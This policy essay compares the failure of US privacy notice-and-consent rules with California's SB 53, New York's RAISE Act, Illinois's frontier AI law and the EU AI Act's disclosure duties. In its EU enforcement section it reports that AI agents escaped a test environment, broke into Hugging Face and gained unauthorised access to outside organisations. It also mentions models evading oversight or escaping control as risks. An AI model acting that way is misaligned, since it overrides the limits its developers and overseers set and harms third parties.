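# Will AI Transparency Laws Repeat the Failure of Privacy Notice and Consent?

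## How fair information principles became notice and consent

A disclosure law requires an organisation to publish facts about its own conduct, in the hope that publication will improve that conduct. Governments use such laws for food labels, company accounts and school results. Since the 1990s, American privacy law has relied heavily on a version called notice and consent, in which a company describes what it does with personal data and a person permits it by agreeing or failing to object. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that did much to spread this model, prefers to call it "notice and choice".

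Notice and consent has a poor reputation even among privacy lawyers, yet legislators have turned to disclosure again. Since 2025 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage severe risks. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, described American state legislators' plans for AI bills in 2026 as "a retreat to notice and choice". Those bills mostly concerned chatbots and automated decisions about individuals, so the label may not fit laws about catastrophic risk. Whether it fits depends on why privacy disclosure failed. Notice and consent began as two parts of a much larger set of principles, and people still disagree about whether those principles were flawed or were never put into practice.

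### The principles of 1973 and 1980

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) asked a committee of academics, state legislators, managers and others to examine what computers were doing to records about people. After hearing more than a hundred witnesses, the committee published its conclusions the following year in HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed a federal "Code of Fair Information Practice" resting on five principles:

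1. No organisation may keep a personal data system whose very existence is secret.
2. A person must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. A person must be able to stop an organisation from using data for a new purpose without their consent.
4. A person must be able to correct a record.
5. An organisation that keeps or uses personal records must make sure the data are reliable for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

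Consent appears in one of the five principles. The detailed requirements under them applied mostly to the record keeper. An organisation would have to name one person responsible for each system, log every access to the data, delete outdated data, and set penalties for any employee who helped punish a whistleblower. Publishing a yearly notice describing the system would be one duty among many. The committee wanted a breach of any requirement to count as an "unfair information practice", subject to criminal penalties, injunctions and private lawsuits, including class actions for punitive damages.

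Congress took the five principles as the basis of the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies. Private business stayed largely outside it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published the most influential version in 1980. The law professor Fred Cate reproduced its eight principles in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (Cate, 2006), a book chapter that became a standard criticism of how governments had applied them. He also asked which of the eight a company must obey regardless of what the individual wants. The table follows his approach.

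| OECD principle | What the company must do | What the person's agreement changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect data within limits, by lawful and fair means | Consent is a condition "where appropriate"; fairness applies anyway |
| Data quality | Keep data relevant to the purpose, accurate, complete and up to date | Nothing |
| Purpose specification | State the purposes by the time of collection, then keep to them or to compatible ones | Consent can open up a further purpose |
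| Use limitation | Refrain from other uses and disclosures | Consent, or legal authority, lifts the limit |
| Security safeguards | Protect data against loss, theft and misuse | Nothing |
| Openness | Make its practices, purposes and identity easy to discover | The principle exists to inform the person |
| Individual participation | Let people see, challenge and correct their data | The principle does nothing until the person asks |
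| Accountability | Answer for compliance with the rest | Nothing |

Quality, security and accountability bind the company even if every customer would waive them. Openness and participation depend on the person to look, ask or complain. Like the first three, limits on purpose bind the company without anyone having to ask, but they have an exception for consent. The easier consent is to get, the weaker these limits are, and Cate gives reasons to think it is very easy to get. One large American bank reported no trouble with European consent rules because it printed the consent clause above the signature line on its account-opening form, so nobody could open an account without agreeing.

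### What the FTC kept

When shops and services moved onto the web in the mid-1990s, no general American statute governed how they handled personal data. The FTC encouraged them to write and post their own rules. In 1998 it told Congress what a good policy should contain, in a chapter entitled *Fair Information Practice Principles*. The agency had reviewed the American, Canadian and European codes and found five principles common to all of them: notice, choice, access, security (which included accuracy) and enforcement.

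It called notice "the most fundamental principle". Notice meant that a company would state, before collecting any information, who was collecting it, what they were collecting, how it would be used, and who else might receive it. Choice, or consent, meant giving people options about secondary uses, which are those beyond what the transaction needs. An opt-in rule forbids a secondary use until the person agrees, while an opt-out rule permits it until the person objects. The two rules differ only when the person does nothing, which is what people usually do.

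The FTC's version drops the limits on collection listed in the table. It also drops the limits on purpose, except for a weak one that gives people a choice about secondary uses. Cate objects that this version lets a company collect whatever it likes as long as its notice is accurate, and that the notice can contain "virtually anything", however unfair.

Cate's chapter overstates the FTC's cuts to the principles in two places. It says that the FTC's list omits data quality entirely, but under the 1998 text data should be "accurate and secure". It also says that the agency dropped enforcement as a core principle in 2000, but the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) still describes enforcement as essential. In the legislation the FTC proposed that year, however, the security principle no longer covered accuracy. Accuracy remained only as the consumer's right to review data and correct mistakes, which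 left consumers to do what had been the company's duty.

The FTC's limited powers explain some of the narrowing. The agency could prosecute "unfair" and "deceptive" practices, but it generally could not make a company adopt a privacy policy or follow the principles. Deception was easier to establish when a company had broken its own published policy, but this approach didn't work against companies that had made no promises. So the agency pressed for more policies, and it succeeded in getting them. Its survey of March 1998, published that June, found that 92 per cent of American commercial sites collected personal information and 14 per cent gave any notice of what they did with it. Two years later, 88 per cent of a random sample had at least one privacy disclosure, but that sample was drawn from a list of the busiest sites, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Among the most popular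 sites alone, the share rose from 71 per cent to 100.

Only 20 per cent of the data-collecting sites in the 2000 random sample addressed notice, choice, access and security even in part, and the FTC used lenient criteria. A site earned credit for access if it let people update an email address, and for security if it included a single sentence on the subject. Outside companies could place tracking files, or cookies, through 57 per cent of the sites, but only about a fifth of those sites mentioned it. Staff also found contradictory policies. One site stated that it "does not sell or rent user information to anyone", but elsewhere in the policy it listed the business partners, sponsors and others who might receive the information. Other sites promised to share nothing without consent but ticked the consent box in advance.

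All of this concerned stated practices. The survey could not test whether any site did what its policy described.

The Commission voted three to two to ask Congress to make the four principles compulsory for consumer websites. In one of the dissents, *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, Leary accepted the need for some legislation but thought that clear and conspicuous notice alone should be enough in most cases. Yet he also saw a danger in counting notices, and in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) he warned that the mere mention of privacy on a site may persuade consumers that the site protects it.

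Congress did not pass the general law. Timothy Muris, the new FTC chairman, thought it was too soon for one. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said the FTC would spend more on privacy and more strictly enforce the promises companies had already made. Companies did not have to write a privacy policy for their websites, but they had to follow any policy they published. These policies became the main instrument of online privacy in the United States, and they still are. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the policies of six American chatbot developers and found that all six appeared to train their models on users' conversations by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. The policies often left out essential information about the developers' practices.

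The same pattern appeared where Congress or a federal department did write privacy rules for an industry. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers banks and other financial institutions. Cate counts three substantive restrictions in its privacy title: on sharing account numbers for marketing, on obtaining records under false pretences, and on passing data to outside marketers after the customer has opted out. The rest is procedure, chiefly a notice that each institution must send every year even if nothing in it has changed. The health privacy rules of 2001 gave patients more say. A hospital needs a signed authorisation for most uses of a record beyond treatment and payment, and cannot refuse treatment to someone who declines to sign. But it must also give patients a separate privacy notice, make a good-faith effort to get them to acknowledge it, and obtain a looser form of agreement for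 things like hospital directories. It must keep proof of notices and acknowledgements for six years, which does not itself protect patients' data.

### What Europe restored

European law kept more of the list. The EU's 1995 data protection directive included purpose limits, data quality and security. It also provided for independent authorities with power to audit data systems, investigate complaints and impose sanctions, an important feature for the comparison with AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, replaced the directive with a single regulation and stronger enforcement. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) explains that under the GDPR a company must process data fairly and for specified purposes, and must also have one of six legal grounds for processing it. A customer's consent is one such ground, but a company that has it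 must still be fair and name a purpose.

So the GDPR restored what the FTC had left out, above all the limit on the purposes for which data can be used. Consent is one of its six legal grounds for processing data, and the strictest, since the person can withdraw it later. The loosest is "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data because its business activities need it, subject to the person's right to object. King and Meinhardt see this as a bias towards accepting that companies will collect some personal data by default. Europeans also still face consent requests, such as cookie banners.

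### Did the principles fail, or did nobody try them?

Cate argues that the fair information principles failed. The early principles aimed at fair handling of data, but in Cate's account, from the 1980s onwards lawmakers reinterpreted them as a way to give people control over information about themselves. Control requires knowledge and choice, so notice and choice displaced the other principles. A company can follow both procedures perfectly and still treat the data badly, yet regulators came to police the procedures. Cate writes that most of the hundreds of enforcement actions in Europe, the United States and elsewhere alleged procedural failures, and few alleged substantive harm to anyone. Until 2005, when it emerged that tens of millions of business records had been hacked, stolen or lost, American regulators had pursued poor security only where a privacy notice had made false claims about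 it.

Cate observes that under notice and consent, companies concentrate on giving notices "in proper form and at the right time" and neglect to protect the data. Though Cate does not use the term, this is symbolic compliance, in which policies, offices and documents appear to obey a law but do little for its purpose.

Cate would replace most of the procedural requirements with substantive rules. Governments would ban uses of data that always cause harm, leave harmless uses alone, and keep consent for intrusive uses where asking for it is likely to work. He models this on fraud law, under which nobody can consent to being defrauded and giving advance notice is no defence. One can accept his diagnosis without accepting his remedy, which defines harm mainly as damage to persons or property and so would leave untouched much of what people dislike about surveillance.

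Privacy advocates replied that the United States had never tried the full set of principles. CDT's *Comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology* (2009), sent to the same FTC round table as Cate's chapter, argued that the agency's regime of notice, choice and security had reached the limits of its usefulness, and urged it to apply all the principles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for minimum legal standards based on fair information practices, after what it called a decade of disappointment with self-regulation. Rubinstein's *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* reports that critics of voluntary codes likewise said companies had applied the principles only weakly or in part.

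The advocates seem to be right about the United States. Congress never imposed the 1973 code, with its access logs and punitive damages, on business, so poor results there cannot count as evidence against the code. Cate partly concedes this by criticizing the principles "as applied today" and proposing to bring back several of the old ones.

Europe had the longer list of principles, but Cate argues that European law slid towards notice and consent anyway. Consent comes first among the directive's grounds for processing, and it can waive many of the substantive protections. If so, adopting fuller principles is no safeguard, because the law can still narrow to notice and consent. But Cate offers thin evidence that this happened in practice. It includes signs warning of security cameras and a British theatre-ticket line that let callers skip its privacy notice. Cate also repeats the scholar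 Amitai Etzioni's observation that Europeans were rarely asked for explicit permission to use their data; only one person in Etzioni's European audiences recalled such a request. That observation fits poorly with a slide towards consent, because companies that seldom ask for it are either relying on some other legal ground or ignoring the law.

The advocates' reply does not explain why the narrowing happened. One likely reason is that notices are easy to check. For the FTC's 1998 survey, forty staff members reviewed about 1,400 websites in two weeks. Finding out whether those sites kept accurate data, or used it only for the stated purposes, would have required looking inside the companies. A regulator with limited powers and a small staff will tend to measure what it can see from outside, and AI regulators will face the same temptation.

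### The disclosure chain

The standard account of how disclosure laws work, which helps to show where they fail, comes from *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007). The book analysed eighteen disclosure policies, including those for corporate accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards, and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. The information was frequently incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who were supposed to use it.

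Their Harvard programme, the Transparency Policy Project, describes success as an "action cycle" of two reactions. People who receive new facts change what they believe and then what they do. The organisations that disclosed the facts notice this change and adjust their own conduct to gain an advantage over competitors. Self-interest drives the cycle, which is why it appeals to governments that would rather not issue orders. The cycle works only if the new facts become part of how people already make decisions, as a calorie count might when they choose lunch.

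The cycle forms a disclosure chain with four links: a company publishes information, someone reads it, the reader acts on it, and the company changes its conduct. Each link depends on the one before it, so even perfect disclosure achieves nothing if no one reads it or if readers can't do anything useful in response.

The bank notices of 2001 are a good first example because the figures in Cate's chapter cover most of the chain. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required every financial institution to send its customers a first privacy notice by 1 July 2001. Conditions were unusually favourable because the notices concerned people's money, the press ran many stories about them, and privacy groups offered to write customers' opt-out letters.

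Publication went well. Tens of thousands of institutions posted about two billion notices, at an estimated cost of $2 billion to $5 billion.

The notices were delivered more successfully than they were read. In a survey that September, 35 per cent of 1,001 respondents could not remember receiving one, although the average American had received a dozen or more. Those who did remember a notice had not necessarily read it. Muris called the notices "barely comprehensible". Even experts could not agree on what a clear one looked like. In June the chairman of a California legislative committee cited American Express's notice as the model for the industry, and three weeks later *USA Today* made it the leading example of a hard-to-follow notice.

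By mid-August fewer than 5 per cent of consumers had opted out, and at many institutions the figure was below 1 per cent. At a dozen notices per consumer and a dollar or more per notice, the notices cost at least $240 for every person who opted out.

The other 95 per cent may have been content, or they may never have opened the envelope. The opt-out rule treats both groups as having agreed, though their silence would have counted as refusal if Congress had chosen opt-in. Consent rates also depend on how people are asked. When the telephone company U.S. West called its customers in 1997 to ask permission to use their calling records, it failed to reach about a quarter of them, and more than a quarter hung up before hearing the question. When it asked at the end of calls that customers had made themselves, 72 per cent said yes.

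Even customers who read a bank's notice carefully could do little in response. The opt-out covered only some transfers of data to outside companies for marketing. Customers who objected to the bank's other practices could only switch banks, after comparing several similar notices to find one with better practices.

Nobody in this episode measured whether banks shared less data after sending the notices, and writing them may have made a few banks look harder at what they were doing. But disclosure is supposed to change a company's conduct through pressure from customers, and a bank faced little pressure when more than 95% of its customers left the default permission to share their data in place. The official response focused on the notices themselves, and in December 2001 the federal agencies held a public workshop, *Get Noticed* (2001), on how to write them more effectively.

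## What frontier AI laws make developers disclose, and to whom

In 2001, banks sent privacy notices to their customers, and nearly all of them did nothing. Under the new AI laws, companies publish documents that anyone can read, and users don't have to agree to anything. But some of the most sensitive information goes to government officials and, in Illinois, to auditors.

California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its text.

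### Which companies and which risks SB 53 covers

The statute defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that concern risk apply only to large developers.

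The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Nearly everything that privacy law deals with falls outside this definition. So would a model that helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal $1 billion between them, because no single incident would be large enough.

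### The frontier AI framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include its thresholds for deciding that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). Another topic is the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades human oversight.

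SB 53 requires a large developer to make promises about catastrophic risk and, most importantly, to comply with them. Breaking those promises is itself a violation. By contrast, the FTC could enforce a privacy policy only if a company had chosen to publish one.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address ten topics, but the developer chooses what to promise on each and can set itself an easy standard. The law sets no maximum level of risk, prescribes no tests and names no result that would stop a release. A developer could apparently cover the topic of outside evaluators by stating that it rarely uses them. Cate's complaint about the contents of privacy notices largely applies to these frameworks too.

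The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the public may not learn for up to a month that the company has weakened a safeguard.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer's report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

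A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put these in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. But the law requires only summaries, so readers get the company's account of its tests but may not get the evidence behind it.

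A developer must publish a transparency report on a model only if it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving an outsider access mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, it does not have to publish a report on it, however capable the model is.

### What only the state sees

Under SB 53, a large developer must privately send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to send, but its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and it must follow that framework.

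The office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Both the summaries and the critical safety incident reports that every frontier developer must file are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, but it is not required to publish anything about the summaries.

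Employees can also tell the state things that a company's own documents leave out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General. A large developer must give these staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to raise a concern.

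### Redactions and false statements

Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It does not have to send the full text to the state, so California officials start with the same redacted framework and transparency report as everyone else.

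No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but unreasonable belief is no defence. The exception could still be wide, because tests for dangerous capabilities often give ambiguous results and a company may have reasonable grounds to read them optimistically.

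Only the Attorney General can sue, and can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but would not face this penalty.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment that produced the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are nearly identical to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. However, a New York framework must describe "in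 detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a Californian one describes how the developer "approaches" it.

The larger differences concern the regulator. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates an office with power to make rules inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers pay for the office in proportional shares. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file that identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts for officials. The office must also agree to any change in the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, which a company in California can change alone. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

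Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act repeats California's ten topics and New York's filing requirement and penalties. It also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so that others can more easily verify claims about models.

The main addition in Illinois's law is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can see the unredacted documents. The company then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the same redacted copy to the state. A private firm hired by the developer will therefore be entitled to see more than the Attorney General routinely receives.

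The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The firm thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers far more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*.

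Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate its risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The EU rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

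A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Providers that do not sign must comply some other way. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a safety framework and a report on each such model, and gives both to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission. The signatory publishes summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risk.

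In Europe the regulator gets the full document and the public may get a summary, while in California the framework is public and the state has no automatic right to a fuller copy.

| Duty | Recipient | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework | Public, with redactions | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report | Public, with redactions | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation; none for smaller developers |
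| California: internal-use summaries and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, exempt from public records law | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation; none for smaller developers |
| New York: framework and transparency report | Public, with redactions | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; none for smaller developers |
| New York: internal-use summaries and incident reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services, exempt from public records law | 1 January 2027 | As above |
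| Illinois: company disclosure statement | Emergency management agency, which publishes a list of filers | 1 January 2027 | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois: transparency report | Public, with redactions | 1 January 2027 (the Act gives no separate date) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; none for smaller developers |
| Illinois: framework | Public, with redactions | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
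| Illinois: yearly audit | Auditor sees everything; public and state get a redacted report | 1 January 2028 or later | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU: summary of training content | Public | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: systemic-risk framework and model reports under the Code | AI Office; summaries for the public where needed | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | As above, for breach of the Act's underlying duties |

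### No user has to agree

A privacy notice informs customers and, through consent, permits the company to use their data. Nothing in the table gives a company that kind of permission. A person who opens a chatbot does not accept the risk that the model will help someone build a weapon, and it would make little sense to ask them to, since most of the victims would be people who had never used the chatbot. The failures of consent itself, such as pre-ticked boxes and opt-outs that nobody uses, therefore have no direct counterpart in these laws.

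Sending information to officials also spares the public the work of comparing documents, which bank customers had to do themselves. An official who reads every large developer's quarterly summaries can, as part of the job, compare them with each other and with last year's.

But the confidential part of the system depends on very few people. If the staff of an emergency agency can't tell a careful risk assessment from a careless one, no outsider can correct them, because internal-use summaries stay in government files that outsiders can't obtain. *USA Today* could criticise American Express's privacy notice because the notice was public.

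Officials who understand a disclosure also need the power to act on it. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports and pass them to the Legislature, the Governor or federal agencies, but the Act gives the office no power to demand further documents, test a model or delay a release. The EU's regulator has powers of this kind and has begun to use them since August 2026.

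### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose the fines in the table, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million. The Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. But the European Commission said its "first tool of choice" would remain "technical compliance dialogues", which are private talks with companies. It said it would use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

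It did so within weeks, during a summer in which OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* recounts that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than thirty providers received one, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

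In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged them insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bank customers could not demand more information when a privacy notice was insufficient, and SB 53 gives Californian officials no express power to demand the assessment behind a quarterly summary they find inadequate. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, so the Office may be asking about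 incidents it has no power to punish.

By November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had had effects, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims on matters such as computing power and evaluation results. A regulator can ask further questions when a company's answers are vague, but it still has to decide whether to believe the new answers.

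The EU could open its first formal cases under the AI Act, against OpenAI and Anthropic, in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

### How California's law narrowed

California's legislature had first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. One of its most controversial provisions, the "kill switch", would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. AI companies fought the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

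Newsom then commissioned a group of experts to write the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025. It favoured transparency and proposed that independent experts test models. According to CSIS, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not require outside checks at first, but legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and removed it before they passed the bill. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that the Assembly rewrote the bill on 5 September, a little over three weeks before Newsom signed it. The only part of the idea left in the law is a requirement that large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and they can report that they used none.

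Similarly, an early version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but the bill met fierce opposition and the requirement was dropped before the governor signed it.

This looks much like what the FTC did to the fair information principles in 1998, when it dropped limits on collection and kept notice. California dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the duty to describe how a company manages the danger. In SB 53's introductory findings, the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section requires it. The FTC and California both kept the parts that an official can check from outside, by seeing whether a document exists and covers the required topics.

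California also wrote into law what the industry was already doing. Its legislators noted in SB 53 that the major AI developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, though not every developer's reporting was good enough. CSIS concludes that the state bills with the heaviest rules failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 still has some value because a large developer can no longer quietly abandon its framework, but it may have changed little at the companies that were already publishing one.

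The two cases differ in who has to make up for the missing rules. The FTC's cuts left customers to find the mistakes in their own records, but California did not give AI users an equivalent task. Without auditors, the Attorney General, whistleblowers and anyone outside government who reads the published documents must do the checking. They are at least better placed than a bank customer to notice a bad answer.

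Illinois partly reversed this narrowing by restoring audits less than a year after California removed them. A Michigan bill would also require audits, but it is not close to passing. Illinois did not restore the limits in SB 1047, however. Its auditors will check whether a company has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, and whether its internal controls work, but they do not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The first audits are not due until 2028, which leaves Congress time to override the state laws, as the White House has urged.

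### Trust but verify

The 2025 California report gave this approach its slogan, "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defence of it. The report starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that rules written early may lock in practices that don't work, while waiting for good evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

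Lawmakers have a better argument for relying on disclosure in frontier AI than the FTC had for relying on privacy notices. In 1998 people already knew what a limit on collecting personal data would look like, because the OECD's principles contained one. Nobody has a comparably settled list of what makes a frontier model safe. If California had written detailed testing rules in 2025, some would probably have been obsolete by the end of 2026.

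California has enacted the "trust" part of "trust but verify" much more fully than the "verify" part. The state can sue over false statements and hear from whistleblowers, but it has no auditors to send in and no express power to examine a model. Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

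The state will also have to find people who can do the work. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that regulators and developers recruit from the same small group of experts, and developers can usually pay more. The moves don't discredit the report, and it is good for the state to employ someone who has studied the law closely.

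The argument also depends on disclosure being only a first stage. The Carnegie paper says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Muris made a similar case in 2001 for postponing a general privacy law, and the United States still relies mainly on companies' own privacy promises.

The state laws contain only weak protection against the same outcome. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but the Act does not require it to assess whether the duties are working. New York's office and the Illinois agency have a broader task, because their annual reports must include any changes to the law that they recommend. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029.

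## Who reads privacy notices and who reads AI safety documents

"Trust but verify" depends on somebody reading what AI companies publish. Privacy law relied on customers to read privacy notices, but researchers found that almost none did. Defenders of disclosure reply that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. That has worked badly in consumer markets, but it has a better chance with AI, where there are far fewer documents and the readers can be professionals.

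### The cost of reading everything

Under the FTC's model, people would read the privacy policy of each website they visited and favour the sites with better protections. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor calculated what it would take for every American internet user to read each site's policy once a year.

"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" measured the policies of the 75 most popular sites, which ran from 144 to 7,669 words, and took 2,514 words as typical. Reading that many words takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute, a normal speed for someone with a high school education. The paper estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. It valued an hour at work at twice the average wage, because the employer loses overheads as well as pay, and an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage, roughly what studies suggest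 people think their leisure is worth.

| | At work | At home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites visited in a year | 467 | 995 | 1,462 |
| Hours of reading, at ten minutes a site | 78 | 166 | 244 |
| Value of an hour | $35.86 | $4.48 | |
| Cost per person | $2,791 | $743 | $3,534 |
| Cost for 221 million users | $617 billion | $164 billion | $781 billion |

The reading would take 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

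The dollar total is less certain than the hours. Nearly four-fifths of it comes from the high value placed on time at work, and if every hour were valued at the leisure rate, the total would be about $240 billion. The number of sites is also partly a guess. Nielsen, which measures internet audiences, had only weekly and monthly counts, so McDonald and Cranor scaled up the monthly figures to cover a year. The only outside check they found was a study of 25 people. But even if the true number of sites is half their estimate, the reading would still take 122 hours a year, not counting time spent comparing different sites' policies.

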